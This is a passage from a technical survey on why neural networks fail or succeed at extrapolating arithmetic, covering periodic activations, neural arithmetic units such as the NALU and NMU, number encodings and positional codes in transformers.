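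Sine units repeat, but Ziyin and colleagues note that they are hard to train. Shifting a unit's total by a full period leaves its output unchanged, so there are endless equivalent solutions, and the gradient at one point gives no information about the overall rhythm. They propose an activation that rises while it ripples, which they call Snake:

*x* + (1/*a*) sin²(*ax*),

where *a* sets the frequency of the ripple. They prove that a wide enough network with one hidden layer of Snake units can approximate any reasonably smooth periodic function over the whole number line. In their demonstration with *a* = 10, a Snake network continued a sine wave past its training range with the right frequency and slightly the wrong height.

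The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the set-up and reports that training often pushed the frequency in Snake networks as high as it would go, missing the solutions that match the target's real frequencies. When training could adjust *a* as well, the networks failed to learn even the Snake function. These results considerably weaken the case for periodic units.

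### Networks that drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) describe behaviour that seems to contradict the straight-line theorems. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy or rotated pictures. The outputs tended to move towards a constant, close to the single answer that would give the lowest training loss if it were used for every input. For squared loss, this is the average of the training answers. The average of the 10,000 sums is 99, so an adding network that behaved this way would give something close to 99 for 5,000 + 5,000.

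Their explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to only a few directions of internal activity. Unfamiliar pictures produce activity that lies largely outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases alone determine the output, which is then roughly the best constant. The pattern has exceptions. When the experimenters added speckled noise to photographs of faces, a network's age estimates moved away from the constant, possibly because it processed the speckles as wrinkles.

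Large numbers are unfamiliar in another way, in their distance from the origin. The pair (5,000, 5,000) lies in the same direction as (50, 50) but further out, so the weights respond to it in full and the signal grows. Kang and colleagues' theory does not cover this case, because it assumes inputs of length at most 1. The two sets of results therefore seem compatible. Rocha and colleagues reconcile them in much the same way, by restricting their claims about divergence to networks that have no upper limit on their outputs and do not normalise their internal activity.

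Layer normalisation rescales the activity in a layer to a standard average and spread, whatever its original size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that an infinitely wide, fully connected network with at least one such operation has a bounded output after training, however far the input is from the training data. The bound helps prevent absurd predictions of, say, a person's age. But sums have no upper bound, so such a network must get addition wrong once the sums are large enough.

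### Leaving only straight parts to learn

If ReLU networks can continue only straight lines, a designer can arrange the calculation so that straight lines are all that training has to supply. Xu and colleagues develop this idea with the shortest-path problem. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges with given lengths, and the task is to find the length of the shortest route between two points. The Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeating one update,

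*d*<sub>*k*</sub>(*u*) = min over neighbours *v* of [*d*<sub>*k*−1</sub>(*v*) + *w*(*v*, *u*)],

where *d*<sub>*k*</sub>(*u*) is the shortest distance from the start to *u* using at most *k* edges and *w*(*v*, *u*) is the length of the edge from *v*. If *u* has one neighbour at distance 3 along an edge of length 4 and another at distance 5 along an edge of length 1, the candidates are 7 and 6, and the update gives 6.

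A graph neural network has almost the same form. In each round, a small ReLU network processes every neighbour separately, and a fixed operation combines the results. If that operation is the minimum, the small network only has to learn to add a distance and an edge length, which is linear. More often, the operation is a sum. The ReLU parts would then have to learn curved functions to recover the minimum, and they compute these inaccurately outside the training range.

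Xu and colleagues trained both versions on graphs of 20 to 40 points with edge lengths from 1 to 5, and tested them on graphs of 50 to 70 points with lengths up to 10. The version with the minimum extrapolated much better, while the choice mattered less inside the training range. Errors were high when the training graphs had very few or very many edges. The experiment tested longer edges and larger graphs but not longer chains of steps, because the experimenters chose start and end points close enough for the network's three rounds to be sufficient. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) keeps the minimum in the network and adds a penalty to the loss that favours weights of zero, which should leave less room for rules that fit the training graphs by accident.

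This is the clearest case so far of a network following a procedure on unseen numbers, but the network learned only a small part of the procedure, a single addition. The designers built in the repetition and the step that takes the minimum.

The nonlinear part can also go into the inputs. Squaring becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, since log *x*² = 2 log *x*, and building logarithms into a network is one way to make units that multiply exactly. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the motion of stars under gravity. Networks that received masses and positions did poorly on unseen masses and distances. The results improved when the input included each star's mass times its displacement, divided by the cube of the distance. This quantity adds no new information, but with it the network only has to learn a sum.

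*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) trains a network to predict how a known result changes when the input shifts, instead of predicting each result directly. In the paper's example, a cannon has fired test shots at speeds from 30 to 60, and hitting the target requires a speed of 65. The network learns from pairs of known shots how a shift in speed changes the trajectory, then applies a shift of +5 to the known trajectory at 60. This replaces an unseen operand, 65, with a new combination of a familiar starting point and a familiar shift.

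That helps, but it does not remove the difficulty. To get from 10² to 12² the network must add 2 × 10 × 2 + 2² = 44, so it must learn how the effect of a shift depends on the starting point. Every training pair ends at 10 or below, so all the combinations of starting point and shift that go past 10 are missing. They form a connected block, much like the one in the addition table on which GPT-2 failed. The largest shift between 0 and 10 is also only 10, so a single familiar shift can reach 20 at most. Ousherovitch and Wang report large improvements over other methods on several kinds of task, and they limit the approach to problems whose cases are related in a regular way.

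### Whether only the right mechanism extrapolates

Rocha and colleagues conclude from results like these that a system is right outside its training data only if the representation it uses there is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. Under this criterion, which they call "exactness at inference", the representation's parts and operations must correspond to those of the mechanism and preserve its relations for every permitted input. Training may use gradient descent or any other approximate method, as long as the system ends up executing the right structure.

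The best evidence for this is that the failures are selective. A ReLU network that learns |*x*|, the size of a number without its sign, extends it beyond the training range with essentially no error, because |*x*| consists of two straight lines. The same kind of network fails on *x*². Too little data or poor training in general should make both fail. Rocha and colleagues add a second condition, that the training range must include every bend in the target. For example, a network can represent a zigzag with fifty teeth, but it cannot learn all fifty from training data that covers only three.

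They also trained networks on a function with two inputs, sin(*x*² + *y*²), using points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, and tested them at distances between 2.2 and 4. Comparing the results in the two ranges shows whether a network learned a rule that holds outside the training range or only fit the training data.

| Model | Training loss | Error at unseen distances |
|---|---|---|
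| ReLU network | 0.00029 | 2.33 |
| Network with sine units | 0.0000025 to 0.000046 | 1.10 to 1.31 |

The sine networks fitted the training data far better, but outside it they did worse than always answering zero, which is never off by more than 1 because a sine never exceeds 1 in size. A program that searched through formulas recovered sin(*x*² + *y*²) itself. Because the formula repeats, 56.3% of the distant test points correspond to values that the training data had covered. On those points the recovered formula had an error of about 10<sup>−16</sup>, while a group of six neural networks had an error of 4.43, no better than their 4.21 on the other points. However, the program's list of operations included the sine, and when the experimenters removed it, the program returned a wrong formula.

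Another experiment shows that a model can be exact in one respect but not in another. The networks had to predict 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance from the centre. They computed *r* exactly, by design, and learned the rest from data. At unseen angles their error was 0.046, because turning around the centre does not change *r*. At unseen distances it was 4.88, worse than the 2.42 of ordinary networks. Rocha and colleagues conclude that an output is limited by every learned component on the path to it, which also fits the shortest-path result.

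The criterion predicts well which functions a given network can continue outside its range, but it has some problems as a universal claim. Structural equivalence already requires agreement on every permitted input, so a system that is right everywhere comes close to meeting it by definition. This requirement is also stricter than many uses need, since a line that gives 120 for 11² is wrong by less than 1%.

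It is also unclear how the criterion treats ordinary trained networks, because training tends to stop at weights near the right values. If an adding network ends with a weight of 1.0001 on each operand, rounding to the nearest whole number corrects the error for sums below 5,000 but not above. Such a network has the right form but slightly wrong constants. Rocha and colleagues count learned straight-line functions among the successes, so in practice they seem to require the right form and tolerate small errors in the constants.

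The Snake networks and the missing directions show that having the right form available is also not enough. Rocha and colleagues say that the criterion is "not a theorem", and they name results that would refute it. One would be a learned approximation that matches a curved mechanism exactly on test inputs chosen to make the approximation fail. Another would be accuracy outside the range that keeps improving with more data or larger networks, even though the network cannot represent the target.

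Their measurements of numerical functions come from small networks that receive numbers as magnitudes, so 10,000 is a point far from the training data. A network that reads digits receives 10,000 as a 1 and four 0s, all familiar symbols, so the straight-line theorems don't directly predict what it will do.

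## Network units built to compute exact arithmetic

A ReLU network that receives numbers as magnitudes can extrapolate addition beyond its training range but not multiplication, because its output eventually becomes linear as the inputs grow. One remedy is to build arithmetic operations into the network's units, so that the network only has to learn which operation to apply and to which operands. With the correct weights, such a unit gives the right answer for operands of any size. Learning those weights has proved much harder than designing the unit.

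### The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit

Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) began this line of work with *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*. They first had ordinary networks copy a number from input to output, a task even easier than addition. For each of several activation functions, they trained 100 small networks on numbers between −5 and 5. The average error rose outside that range for every function, most steeply for the S-shaped ones.

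Their own unit, the NALU, contains two calculations that share one set of weights. The first is a weighted sum,

*a* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*x*<sub>*n*</sub>.

A weight of 1 adds an input, −1 subtracts it and 0 ignores it. To favour these three values, the unit computes each weight as tanh(*u*) × *σ*(*v*), where *σ* is the sigmoid and training adjusts *u* and *v*. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1 and the sigmoid at 0 and 1, so the weight tends to settle near −1, 0 or 1. The weight cannot reach 1 exactly, and getting within 0.00001 of it requires *v* to exceed about 11.5, where the sigmoid is so flat that the gradient has almost vanished.

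The second calculation multiplies. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the unit adds logarithms with the same weights and then converts the total back:

*m* = exp(*w*<sub>1</sub> ln(|*x*<sub>1</sub>| + *ε*) + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub> ln(|*x*<sub>*n*</sub>| + *ε*)).

The small constant *ε* keeps the logarithm defined when an input is zero. Here a weight of −1 divides. A gate *g* between 0 and 1, itself a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the inputs, then mixes the two results:

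*y* = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *m*.

Suppose the inputs are 42, 57 and an irrelevant 9, and the weights are 1, 1 and 0. The first calculation gives 42 + 57 = 99. The second adds the logarithms of 42 and 57 and gives exp(3.738 + 4.043) = 2,394, which is 42 × 57. The unit outputs the sum if the gate is 1 and the product if it is 0. With 4,200 and 5,700 as operands, the same weights give 9,900 and 23,940,000, whatever the training range was.

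Trask and colleagues scored each network's error so that an untrained network gets 100 and a perfect one gets 0. Outside the training range, the NALU scored 0.0 on both sums and products, while an ordinary network scored 42.6 and 10.1. It was weakest at division, scoring 0.7 when it received all the inputs at once but over 999 when they arrived one at a time. A larger network with the NALU as its last layer, trained on series of ten images, counted handwritten digits in series of a thousand with an average error of about 4. A standard recurrent network, which processes a series item by item, had an average error of nearly 200.

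### Where the logarithm and the gate fail

In *Neural Arithmetic Units*, Madsen and Johansen (2020) rewrite the second calculation without logarithms. Since exp(*w* ln *z*) = *z*<sup>*w*</sup>, it becomes

*m* = (|*x*<sub>1</sub>| + *ε*)<sup>*w*<sub>1</sub></sup> × … × (|*x*<sub>*n*</sub>| + *ε*)<sup>*w*<sub>*n*</sub></sup>.

A negative number has no real logarithm, so the unit discards the sign of each input before taking logarithms and never restores it. Every factor is therefore positive, and so is *m*, whatever the weights. For −3 × 4, the unit gives 12 instead of −12.

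Inputs near zero cause problems during training. If *ε* is 10<sup>−7</sup> and an input is 0, a weight of −0.5 turns that input into a factor of about 3,162, and a weight of −1 turns it into ten million. The weights start at random values on both sides of zero, so a unit that is learning to multiply can easily produce factors this large. A larger *ε* reduces them but makes the arithmetic less accurate. With *ε* at 0.1, the unit computes 0.2 × 0.3 as 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, twice the right answer.

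One problem with the gate is that it can switch operations when the inputs change sign. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) illustrates this with an example from Schlör and colleagues, in which a unit has to learn both 2 + 2 = 4 and (−2) + (−2) = −4. Reversing the signs of the inputs reverses the sign of the gate's weighted sum, *z*. Because *σ*(−*z*) = 1 − *σ*(*z*), a gate value of 0.99 for the first problem becomes 0.01 for the second, so the unit multiplies and gives roughly 4 instead of −4. Schlör and colleagues' improved version, iNALU, avoids this with a gate that does not depend on the inputs.

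A gate that stops just short of 1 causes small errors in the training range but large ones outside it. At 0.99, the unit gives 2.9925 for 1.5 + 1.5 but 298 for 100 + 100, because the product still has a weight of 0.01 and grows much faster than the sum.

Madsen and Johansen found that both calculations usually improved early in training and that the gate then settled on one of them, seemingly at random. If the gate settles on the wrong one, the right calculation no longer affects the output and receives no gradient. Replacing the two calculations with better ones did not solve this problem.

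### Separate units for sums and products

Madsen and Johansen therefore dropped the gate and designed one unit for each job. Their Neural Addition Unit (NAU) computes the same weighted sum as the NALU, but training adjusts the weights directly, and after each step the program cuts any weight outside −1 to 1 back to the nearer limit. The Neural Multiplication Unit (NMU) keeps its weights between 0 and 1 and computes

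*m* = (*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + 1 − *w*<sub>1</sub>) × … × (*w*<sub>*n*</sub>*x*<sub>*n*</sub> + 1 − *w*<sub>*n*</sub>).

A weight of 1 makes an input's factor equal to the input, and a weight of 0 makes the factor 1, which leaves the product unchanged. With inputs 42, 57 and 9 and weights 1, 1 and 0, the unit computes 42 × 57 × 1. Because it uses no logarithms, it can also multiply negative numbers, as in −3 × 4, and zero, but it cannot divide.

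Both units need a push towards whole-number weights, which comes from a regulariser, an extra term in the loss. This one is the average over all weights of

min(|*w*|, 1 − |*w*|),

so a weight of 0.7 contributes 0.3 and a weight of 0 or 1 contributes nothing. The term drives each weight to the nearest whole number even if that is the wrong one. For that reason it starts at zero strength and grows only after the weights have had time to approach a solution. In the primer's experiments it began after 20,000 of 50,000 training steps and reached full strength at 35,000.

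Even so, a larger network containing an NMU can give right answers without learning the intended solution. In one experiment, an image-reading network passed its output to an NMU, which had to multiply handwritten digits. The image network could output 81 for a picture of a nine and leave the NMU's weight at 0.1, because 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. The answers were right, but neither part had learned its intended function. Madsen and Johansen added a second regulariser to prevent this.

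### Counting successes over many seeds

Trask and colleagues' scaled errors are a poor measure of whether a unit is exact. If the correct products are near 10,000 and an untrained network outputs something near zero, a trained network with a typical error of 200 still scores 0.0 after rounding. A single good run also doesn't show how often training succeeds.

In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) replace the mean error with a pass-or-fail test. They simulate a nearly perfect unit, whose weights are off by 0.00001, and compute its squared error on values outside the training range. A trained unit passes if its error is lower. They repeat the training with many seeds, which set the random starting weights and examples, and report the share of runs that pass. The paper summarises 4,800 such experiments.

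Their task has 100 inputs. The network must find two overlapping groups of 25, add up each group and apply an operation to the two totals. Training values lie between 1 and 2, and test values between 2 and 6. The table combines results from both of their papers, with 100 seeds for each figure. The middle column gives results for the NALU's sum or product calculation without the gate.

| Operation on the two totals | NALU | One NALU calculation, no gate | NAU, or NAU followed by NMU |
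|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 0% | 31% | 98% |
| Division | 0% | 0% | not possible |

Removing the gate is enough to fix addition and subtraction. Plain linear layers also succeeded in every run on addition but in only 7% of runs on subtraction, so a special unit adds little for addition alone. Madsen and Johansen don't think their figures contradict the original ones, since a unit that usually fails can still produce one excellent run.

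A network can pass the test without having weights close to whole numbers. In the addition runs that passed without a gate, the weight farthest from a whole number was off by 0.23 on average, probably because two layers can divide the same total between them in many ways. The NAU reduced this average to 0.00003.

### How much depends on the training range

Mistry and colleagues simplified the task to a single unit with two inputs, both operands, so the unit only has to learn the weights for one operation. They trained each unit on nine ranges, with 25 seeds per range, and tested it on larger values or wider ranges, for example 2 to 6 after training on 1 to 2. The success rates below include the Real NPU, a division unit that Heim and colleagues introduced in 2020.

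| Training range | NALU, *a* + *b* | NALU, *a* × *b* | iNALU, *a* × *b* | NMU, *a* × *b* | Real NPU, *a* ÷ *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 to −10 | 68% | 52% | 12% | 100% | 4% |
| −2 to −1 | 64% | 12% | 68% | 80% | 84% |
| −1.2 to −1.1 | 40% | 0% | 12% | 68% | 12% |
| −0.2 to −0.1 | 52% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| −2 to 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 16% | 60% | 4% | 100% | 88% |
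| 1 to 2 | 80% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 76% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| 10 to 20 | 20% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Average | 46% | 24% | 66% | 94% | 38% |

An experimenter who used only the range 1 to 2 would conclude that the Real NPU had solved division and that the NALU could add but not multiply. One who used only 10 to 20 would conclude that the Real NPU had not solved division and that the NALU could multiply but not add. The NAU passed every run on addition and subtraction, and the iNALU passed every run on addition. However, 25 successes in 25 runs are still compatible with a true success rate of about 87%.

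Some of the failures follow from the formulas. The argument about reversed signs predicts the NALU's zero for addition between −2 and 2. The NMU does poorly on some ranges for a different reason. For an input of −1.15, its factor falls from 1 at *w* = 0 to −1.15 at *w* = 1, crossing zero at about *w* = 0.47, in the middle of the range of starting weights. With both weights at 0, the unit outputs 1, not far from the right answer of about 1.32, and a small increase in either weight makes the output worse. Training can therefore get stuck there. For inputs between −20 and −10, the factor crosses zero below *w* = 0.1, lower than any starting weight, and all 25 runs passed.

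When Mistry and colleagues added eight irrelevant inputs, even the NAU began to fail at addition on the ranges from 1.1 to 1.2 and from −1.2 to −1.1. It failed at subtraction on the same ranges with 98 irrelevant inputs. The inputs within each range are nearly equal, so a mixture of the wrong ones gives almost the right sum. The error shows up when the network is tested on values between 1.2 and 6. Nearly equal inputs may also explain why none of Madsen and Johansen's multiplication networks learned from values between 1.1 and 1.2 in the task with 100 inputs.

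### Division

The Real NPU keeps the logarithm but restores the sign. It assigns *π* to each negative input and 0 to each positive one, multiplies these values by the weights, and takes the cosine of their sum. The cosine is −1 for an odd number of negative operands and 1 for an even number. For −12 ÷ 4, the weights are 1 and −1, the logarithms give 3, and multiplying by cos *π* = −1 gives −3. An extra gate for each input turns irrelevant inputs into 1.

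Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021) tried to improve on this in *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*. They limited the Real NPU's weights to between −1 and 1 and pushed them towards whole numbers. They also designed the Neural Multiplicative Reciprocal Unit, which receives every input together with its reciprocal. To compute 12 ÷ 4, it selects 12 and 1/4 from the list 12, 4, 1/12, 1/4 and multiplies them. The unit never has to learn a negative weight, but an input near zero still has a huge reciprocal, which can make the gradients explode. Mistry and colleagues therefore capped the gradient's size at each training step.

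The modified Real NPU passed in 85.3% of runs and the new unit in 91.6% when two operands were among ten inputs drawn from the same nine ranges. When the ten inputs came from the wider ranges of −50 to 50 or −100 to 100, these two units and a third design failed in every run.

Division is difficult partly because a tiny change in a divisor near zero can change the answer a lot. For example, the reciprocal of 0.001 is 1,000, but that of 0.0011 is about 909. Even with the correct weights set by hand, test errors grew as the inputs approached zero. A unit that fails a test on very small inputs may therefore still have learned the correct weights.

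### What is left for training to find

A successful unit extrapolates. Each of its weights may be off by up to 0.00001, which allows an error of about 0.001 on 42 + 57, and rounding would still give the right whole number for sums up to about 50,000. The NAU was more precise in the two-input addition test, where its weights reached 1 to machine precision, so only the computer's number format limits the numbers it can add.

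But training these units only finds which operands to use and, in the NALU's case, which operation. The network does not learn how to add or multiply. Once the NMU's weights are 1 and 1, the computer's processor does the multiplication, including every carry. This makes the high failure rates more striking, since training only has to find the right setting among a few whole numbers, and the designer has already supplied the hard part. These units also provide little evidence about whether a network could work out a procedure from examples.

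These units have become more reliable mostly by leaving less to training. The NALU has to learn both the operation and the operands, and on the task with 100 inputs it succeeded in at most 14% of runs. The NAU and NMU have to learn only the operands. *The Domain Mixed Unit* (Curry, 2025) describes a unit that learns only the operation. Its operand weights stay fixed at 1 and 1, or at 1 and −1, and training adjusts only two gate values, which choose between addition and multiplication or between subtraction and division. It passed all 900 runs, covering four operations, nine ranges and 25 seeds. That beats every earlier unit on division, but the earlier units had to learn their operand weights. When Curry let training adjust these weights as well, the unit succeeded much less often. No single unit yet learns both the operation and the operands reliably, as the NALU was meant to.

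Recent work on language models goes further and fixes the whole calculation. *IGC* (2025) places a calculator inside a trained language model. The calculator works on discrete digits and no gradient passes through it, so the model learns only to find the operands in the text and pass them in. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) sets the weights of each module by hand instead of training them. Each module carries out one step of a chosen algorithm exactly, so the result is correct by design.

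When a model must still learn to connect the arithmetic to the text, adding arithmetic units improves accuracy but does not eliminate errors. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) adds layers for number operations to a language model and tests it on addition and subtraction problems built from templates. With numbers of the same lengths as those in training, the model solved 85.1% of the problems, compared with 54.2% for the base model. With numbers of 14 to 20 digits, longer than any in training, it solved 39.7%, compared with 1.3%. Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the layers.

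Another approach is to let the network learn the operation itself and to show it the intermediate steps. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) does this with digits, and contrasts its method with the Neural GPU, an earlier network that learned binary arithmetic from questions and answers alone. Only a few seeds and settings of the Neural GPU worked for numbers of 2,000 digits, and all the trained models failed on some highly regular problems with just a few digits. Results can therefore depend on the seed even in networks that don't receive numbers as magnitudes. Showing the steps made training simpler and, according to the paper, more robust. The evidence for robustness is still thin, and *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), which uses the same kind of network, acknowledges that its comparisons of training schedules used a single seed each.

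## How the way a number is written decides whether an unseen value has familiar parts

Whether a number is new to a network depends partly on how it is written. Suppose training on the numbers from 0 to 99 leaves out the operand 57. A network with one token per number has an untrained embedding for 57, while a network that reads digits has trained on nine other numbers with a 5 in the tens place and nine with a 7 in the units place.

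In some formats, a number outside the training range can still have familiar parts. In binary, the training numbers from 0 to 99 take up to seven digits, which can represent any number up to 127. The number 120 (1111000 in binary) is larger than every training value, but each of its seven places held both a 0 and a 1 in training.

| Format | 57, left out of training | 120 | 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
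| One token per number | untrained token | untrained token | untrained token |
| Decimal digits | familiar digits in familiar places | new hundreds digit | new hundreds digit |
| Binary digits | familiar digits in familiar places | familiar digits in familiar places | new eighth digit |

Even when every part of an unseen number is familiar, the network can get the answer wrong by combining the parts incorrectly. If a part never appeared in training, the network has learned nothing about it to combine with the others.

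### Weights that never change

An embedding works like the set of weights leaving an input that is 1 when its token is present and 0 otherwise. In a training step, the weight from an input *x* to a unit in the next layer changes by

Δ*w* = *η* × *δ* × *x*,

where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and *δ* is the error signal that reaches the unit. If *x* is always 0, the change is always 0, however large the error. The embedding of an unseen 57 therefore keeps its random starting values, unless the training method also shrinks all weights a little at each step.

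The psychologist Gary Marcus built an argument about human thought on this equation. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers, with one input and one output for each digit. The network learned the task when trained on all 1,024 numbers, but when trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0, it failed to copy odd ones. In a later book chapter, *Relations between Variables* (2003), a four-digit version generally turned 1111 into 1110.

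Both ends of the network contribute to this failure. The last input digit is 0 in every even number, so the weights leaving it never change. The weights entering the last output do change, by

Δ*w* = *η* × (*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*) × *h*,

where *t* is the target for that output, *o* is its actual value and *h* is the activity of the unit that feeds it. The target is always 0, so training pushes this output towards 0 whatever the input is. The targets of the other nine outputs do not appear in the formula, so the fact that they have learned to copy has no effect on the tenth.

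Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples, but the network still failed on odd numbers. To give it experience with the last digit, he also trained it to copy all the numbers, including odd ones, before training it to reverse the digits of even numbers only. It still could not reverse odd numbers. A digit therefore has to vary during training on the task itself, not just in an earlier task.

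The answer 1110 is consistent with every training example, much as quus is consistent with every past sum. When Marcus informally asked people, they nearly always answered 1111. He concluded that networks of this kind cannot extend a rule like copying beyond what he calls the training space, the set of inputs in which each feature has a value it also had somewhere in training.

That conclusion depends on the number's format and the network's design. As Marcus points out, a network that receives the number as one magnitude can copy both odd and even numbers with a single weight of 1. His argument also applies only to networks that train each weight independently. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in the text, so what it learns about digits at one position can in principle carry over to another.

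### Leaving out whole numbers

*Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) tested a transformer-based network on operands that never appeared in training. The network added numbers from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits. It had one learned vector for each of the eight places, and all 256 numbers shared these vectors. A number's embedding was the sum of the vectors for the places that held a 1, so the embedding of 9, or 00001001, was the vector for the units place plus the vector for the eights place.

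The network scored 100% when it trained on 89 or more of the 256 numbers, 99% with 76 and 96.53% with 64. Sixty-four numbers form only 4,096 ordered pairs, about 6% of all possible pairs. If each number had its own token, the other 192 numbers would have had untrained embeddings.

However, Yan and colleagues chose the missing numbers at random. About half of any random set of 64 numbers have a 1 in a given place, so all eight vectors received plenty of training. If they had left out every number from 128 upwards, the vector for the top place would never have changed, as in Marcus's experiment. The result shows that a network can fill gaps inside the range it was trained on, but it doesn't test value extrapolation.

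They also plotted the embeddings and found that unseen numbers lay in their logical positions among the trained ones. The design guarantees much of this, because the embedding of 57 is the sum of four vectors already trained on other numbers, so it must fit the pattern those numbers form.

Binary digits helped even when no number was missing from the training data. On sorting lists of eight numbers, a standard transformer placed 93.11% of the numbers correctly when each had its own embedding, and 96.67% when they were written in binary. With separate embeddings, it often confused close values such as 53 and 54.

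The "execution engine" is a separate part of the design. After each step, the network updates a mask that hides the entries it has already dealt with, then runs again on the rest. After training on lists of up to eight numbers, it sorted lists of 100 without error, while the standard transformer's accuracy fell below 10%. The longer lists contained values from the same range, so the network was extrapolating to longer lists of familiar values, and the designers had built in the repetition.

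### The dropped leading digit

When a network that reads digits fails on larger numbers, its errors can follow an exact rule. In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained small GPT-style transformers on 10,000 sums of three-digit numbers, about 1% of the possible pairs. They padded each number to five digits with leading zeros, so 349 + 705 was entered as 00349 and 00705. The networks scored about 100% on new three-digit sums and 0% on longer ones throughout training.

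For 1,349 + 2,705, the network gave 1,054, which is 349 + 705. For every pair of numbers below 10,000, its output was

(*a* mod 1000) + (*b* mod 1000),

so only the last three digits of each operand counted. By this rule, 1,234 + 2,111 yields 345. Networks trained on multiplication behaved in the same way and gave 32,768 for 3,128 × 4,256, the product of 128 and 256. Changing the thousands digit barely affected even the probabilities that the network assigned to each possible output digit.

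The digits 1 and 2 were familiar, and so was the thousands place, but in training that place had always held a 0. A digit that never changes carries no information about the answer, so training did not push the network to use that place.

Xu, Pan and colleagues also ran versions in which a different digit was always 0 in training. When the units digit was always 0, the network later ignored units, so it would treat 349 + 705 as 340 + 700 and give 1,040. When the tens digit was always 0, it would treat the same sum as 309 + 705 and give 1,014. Both versions scored 100% on sums like those in training and 0% on the others. The number 349 lies well inside the training range in both cases, so the operand's size cannot cause this failure.

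This result looks different from Shintani's, where extra leading zeros alone made nearly every answer wrong. Those zeros moved the digits to new positions in the text, whereas here the padding kept every digit in its usual position and the network was still as good with three-digit numbers as before. A network can therefore score 0% and still do much of the arithmetic correctly, though it is unclear whether this one used unit rules to do it.

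The pattern was the same in three sizes of network and with up to 50,000 training examples. Xu, Pan and colleagues suggest that it may extend to large language models, but their networks had at most six layers, so this is little more than a conjecture.

### Codes for position

Without a code for each token's position, a transformer could not distinguish 42 from 24. An absolute code gives each position its own learned list of numbers, which the network adds to the token's embedding. A relative code represents the distance between two tokens, such as "one place to the right", and the same code applies anywhere in the text.

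In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared the two on addition. They trained networks on numbers of up to five digits, and all the networks reached 100% accuracy at those lengths. The table shows accuracy on longer numbers, averaged over three seeds.

| Network | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute code, best result at each length | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
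| Relative code, 6-layer transformer | 100% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 21.3% |
| Relative code, 10-layer transformer | 98.9% | 74.6% | 47.3% | 0.4% |

The larger network did worse here but better with another version of the relative code, so size had no consistent effect.

Jelassi and colleagues argue that an absolute code forces the network to learn addition separately for each position. In support of this, they found that a network with an absolute code learned the digits of the answer one at a time, while one with a relative code learned all but the first and last together. To test whether relative codes help mainly by making it easier to pass a carry to the next column, they also trained networks to add without carries, so that 99 and 35 give 24. Networks with an absolute code still failed on longer numbers, so carries cannot be the main reason.

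Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning*, turned these observations into theorems about networks whose training has fully converged. With an absolute code and *n*-digit training sums, the network should learn

(*a* mod 10<sup>*n*</sup>) + (*b* mod 10<sup>*n*</sup>),

which is the dropped-digit rule in general form. With a relative code, it should apply the same calculation in every column, and this nearly always works for longer numbers too.

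The exceptions come from carries. The two digits in the column to the right usually determine whether a carry comes in. If they add up to 9, the answer depends on the next column to the right, and so on. A network that has learned to use the previous *n* − 1 columns can fail only if the digits in every one of them add up to 9. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so the chance of this happening for any given column is about 1 in 10<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

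For training on five-digit numbers, that is 1 in 10,000. Across all the columns of a 20-digit sum, the network should make a mistake less than 1% of the time, but Jelassi and colleagues examined one network's errors in detail and found that it got 43% of such sums wrong. Long runs of nines can't account for that many errors. Almost all of them were on sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row, and the wrong digits were concentrated in the two leading places. The theorem explains why relative codes can extend addition to longer numbers, but not why real networks fail at the lengths they do.

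The Abacus code, which McLeish and colleagues introduced in 2024, marks each digit by its place within its own number, so the units digits of both operands share a code, as do the tens digits. If the count always started at the same value, training on short numbers would leave the codes for higher places untrained. Training therefore starts the count at a random value, so that short numbers also use the codes that long ones will need. Xu, Zhao and colleagues cite a 16-layer network that used this method and could add 100-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 20 digits. Codes beyond the range of the random starts remain untrained, so the method still has a length limit, though a higher one.

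### A few long examples

If untrained positions were the only obstacle, a few long examples should remove it. Jelassi and colleagues tested this on multiplication, where relative codes alone had failed. The network learned to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples had a 35-digit first operand, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on new problems of that length. Absolute codes also worked, but needed about ten times as many long examples.

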